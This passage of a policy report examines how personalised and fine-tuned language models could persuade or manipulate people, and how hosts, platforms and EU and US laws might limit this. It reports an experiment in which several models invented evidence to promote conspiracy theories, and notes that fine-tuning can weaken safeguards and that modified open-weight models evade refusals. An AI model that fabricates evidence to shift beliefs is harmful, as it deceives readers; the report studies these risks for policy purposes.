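The proposal is meant to keep the benefits of personalisation while limiting its harms, which often have the same causes as the benefits. An assistant tailored closely to its user saves time, but the user may come to depend on it. One that adapts to people's values can serve minorities that a general model neglects, but it can also confirm prejudices and, across a society, leave people with less in common. Warmth makes an assistant pleasant to use and encourages people to confide things they would otherwise keep private. Kirk, Hale and Vidgen (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, add that personalisation could give more people a say in how models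 behave, but could also leave those without access further behind.

Kirk and colleagues described much of this as informed speculation. Later experiments support their worry about attachment to assistants better than their worry about individually targeted persuasion, because information about the reader has usually added little to a message's persuasiveness.

The framework leaves a gap in protection against propaganda. Users have a level of their own, but the people who read what they publish don't, so those readers depend on the two higher levels for protection. A slanted news article is legal in most democracies, so the fixed restrictions wouldn't cover it, and any limit would have to be one a company chose to impose. Kirk and colleagues also assumed that companies would act in good faith or that regulators would make them. They acknowledged that after Meta's release of LLaMA, anyone with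 enough skill and computing power could build a personalised system outside these limits.

### Requiring a model to stay accurate

Accuracy is one requirement that a company could impose at the middle level. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this requirement in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

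| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to lie | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard, allowed to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. A simple instruction to be accurate cut the effect on belief by about 60%. In 15% of the conversations with this instruction, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o still argued for the theory but had only 64% of its usual effect. The averages suggest that the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory and the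 weaker effect in the rest each account for roughly half of the reduction.

The instruction did not noticeably weaken the arguments against the theories. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so accurate evidence mostly favoured the arguments against them. On a political question with good evidence on both sides, a persuader would probably lose much less by staying accurate.

A model can also mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations in favour of a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points. An accuracy rule therefore reduces this kind of persuasion but does not prevent it.

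In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and told them to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Its maker had evidently found a way to prevent most of this misuse without relying on the person writing the instructions. The other three results show that such protection was far from standard. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

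Neither protection restricts someone who runs a model privately. The accuracy instruction is a few sentences in the prompt, so whoever runs the model can remove it. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and say it would not stop a determined abuser. GPT-5.2's refusals come from its training, and customers can't edit its weights because OpenAI keeps them on its own servers. But a customer who gets a refusal can switch to an open-weight model that someone has modified not to refuse.

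### The company that hosts the fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has more control than the maker of an open-weight model. It can inspect the training data, test the adapted model, watch how customers use it and close their accounts. OpenAI had this control when researchers used its service to imitate living authors and to build the reward model in the British persuasion experiments.

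Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). A host therefore has to test the adapted model as well as the original. The brief concludes that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones. That is a fair warning about what customers can produce, but a host that discovers misuse can still switch off the adapted model.

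Hosts also have trouble judging a customer's purpose. A folder of somebody's emails looks the same whether the owner or a thief uploaded it, and a collection of persuasive political arguments could serve a debating club or a propaganda outlet. Checking for consent would be more practical than trying to infer intent. Before training on private messages, for example, a host could send a confirmation request to the address they were sent from. This would stop a stranger with a stolen archive, but not someone who also controls the victim's account.

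The way customers use an adapted model may reveal more about misuse than its training data does. For example, a model that writes thousands of articles a day for dozens of supposedly unrelated newspapers is suspicious even if its training examples are not. But watching for such patterns means reading or analysing customers' requests, which reduces their privacy and gives those with something to hide another reason to run their own models.

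### The platform where the text appears

Platforms can act against a privately run model's output without access to the model. They struggle to recognise personalised text by its wording, but they can also look at accounts' posting times, the connections between accounts and the websites they promote. Reddit said it had identified most of the Zurich researchers' accounts before the moderators revealed the experiment.

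The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

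According to Mayer Brown, the EU's new guidelines also expect an AI agent to disclose whom it is acting for. This would help against assistants with a hidden sponsor, because people who know that a chatbot is a machine may still not know whose interests it serves.

A propagandist has good reason to ignore these duties. Further training can also damage the marks, as the watermark experiments showed. Marking will mostly help platforms identify AI output from people who use commercial services and don't try to hide it. A missing mark will be poor evidence that a human wrote the text.

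Platforms could also correct false claims after people have read them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants whom the model had persuaded learned of the deception and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction was immediate and addressed exactly what each person had heard. A platform rarely knows who believed a post, and many readers have moved on by the time it responds. Labels on individual claims would also miss articles that mislead with true statements.

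People may be more careful about what they share than about what they believe. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a conversation arguing against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations arguing for the theory raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The participants never published anything, so this is only moderate evidence about how they would behave online.

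### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator. An authority has to establish four things:

1. Someone put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
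3. These techniques aimed to distort people's behaviour substantially, or had that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of personalised manipulation, in which a system uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages and causes significant harm. The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The Commission notes that a system may learn such techniques from training on human feedback, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A provider can avoid liability for incidental manipulation if it took suitable precautions.

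Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission reads the ban narrowly because the penalties are severe. The table gives a plausible reading of how the ban would apply to cases like those in earlier sections.

| Case | Technique | Main obstacle to applying the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster imitates a friend's emails to ask for money | Deceptive | Finding the fraudster |
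| An assistant learns to encourage a user's relapse | Possibly manipulative | Whether its provider took reasonable precautions |
| A fake newspaper publishes invented scandals | Deceptive | Linking the articles to a decision and significant harm |
| A chatbot wins over a voter with accurate arguments | None | Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban |

Ordinary personalisation also remains legal. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, explains that advertising tailored to a person's preferences is not inherently manipulative, and neither are companion apps that aim to keep users engaged without manipulating or deceiving them.

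The ban is least suited to small effects on many people. Authorities normally ask whether a technique would substantially impair an average member of the targeted group, although they can consider a particular person when the manipulation is personal. A covert campaign that shifts each reader's views by half a point could affect a close election without seriously impairing anyone's ability to decide.

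A second ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It would cover a system that aims scams at elderly people. It less clearly covers an assistant that singles out users for being gullible or lonely, since the ban lists neither trait.

### When someone who tunes a model becomes its provider

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that people who modify someone else's model take on these duties only if they significantly change its generality, its capabilities or the large-scale risks it poses. The Commission's practical indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

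For a typical language model, the guidelines estimate the number of operations C from the number of weights P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose someone tunes all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens, roughly the amount of text in the largest single-author training set in the book study:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁷) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model of this size on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took some 7.5 × 10²³ operations.

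| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Tuning on 10 million tokens | About 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Original training | About 7.5 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original training | About 2.5 × 10²³ |

The tuning would have to be about 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so in effect a person reaches the threshold by training the model on a third as much text as its maker did. For this Llama, that means about 5 trillion tokens. If the person can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold, which for ordinary models is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. That is still about 70,000 times more than the tuning in the example.

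The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will create no provider duties, so that developers can build on existing models without excessive paperwork. The threshold isn't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how persuasive the result is. The reward model made the small Llama more persuasive without changing its weights. The computing that went into the reward model wouldn't count, because the Commission excludes models that only assist with training. The test is meant to decide who must document a model, so this isn't really a flaw. Even a propagandist who crossed the threshold would mainly have to describe the changes and summarise the new training data.

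Other rules in the Act depend on what a system is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that someone whose changes turn an AI system into a high-risk one may become its provider. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A campaign that adapted a general chatbot to persuade voters might therefore take on much heavier duties, however little training it did. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

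### American laws on large developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not apply to most people who adapt models, because they cover the companies that build the largest ones. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks, allows 15 days for incident reports and protects whistleblowers.

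SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, over a hundred times as many as the small Llama. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but another 5 × 10¹⁷ operations would make no noticeable difference. The catastrophic risks it addresses involve mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage, for instance from biological weapons or cyberattacks. An online forum or propaganda outlet that fine-tunes a small model would have no duties under the law.

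### Should rules target the tuning or the harmful use?

The Stanford brief advises policymakers to focus on overseeing how people use models rather than on whether the models are open or closed. The cases in this report support that advice, because harmless and harmful projects often use the same training. An email assistant and an impersonator can learn from the same 75 messages, so a restriction strict enough to prevent the impersonator would also prevent the mailbox's owner from training the assistant.

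A rule about fine-tuning would also not cover much of the persuasion that researchers have measured, which often came from general models given only a good prompt. But laws against fraud or undisclosed political campaigning can apply whatever method the offender used.

The argument against relying on rules about use is that they often take effect too late. Authorities must first notice the text, work out who produced it and show that it did harm, and each step is difficult when the text looks human and the operator is abroad. Companies that host fine-tuning or release powerful models can act before any text is published, and there are far fewer of them than there are people who might misuse the models. Stopping an unusually persuasive model at the source would be much easier than pursuing thousands of users after it has been distributed.

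That argument justifies checks by hosts on a few sensitive jobs, such as training on another person's private messages, but not a general duty to register or license fine-tuning. Nobody can see what a person trains on a laptop, so such a duty would mostly burden people willing to obey it. Makers can still decide whether to release the weights of models that people could run privately, and authorities can pursue any fraud or deception that follows.

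Enforcement will be easiest against established companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on discussions with developers about compliance and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. A propaganda network in Moscow has no reason to join such discussions or pay a European fine. Governments and platforms can still block its websites, remove the accounts that promote them and warn the public about its false stories.
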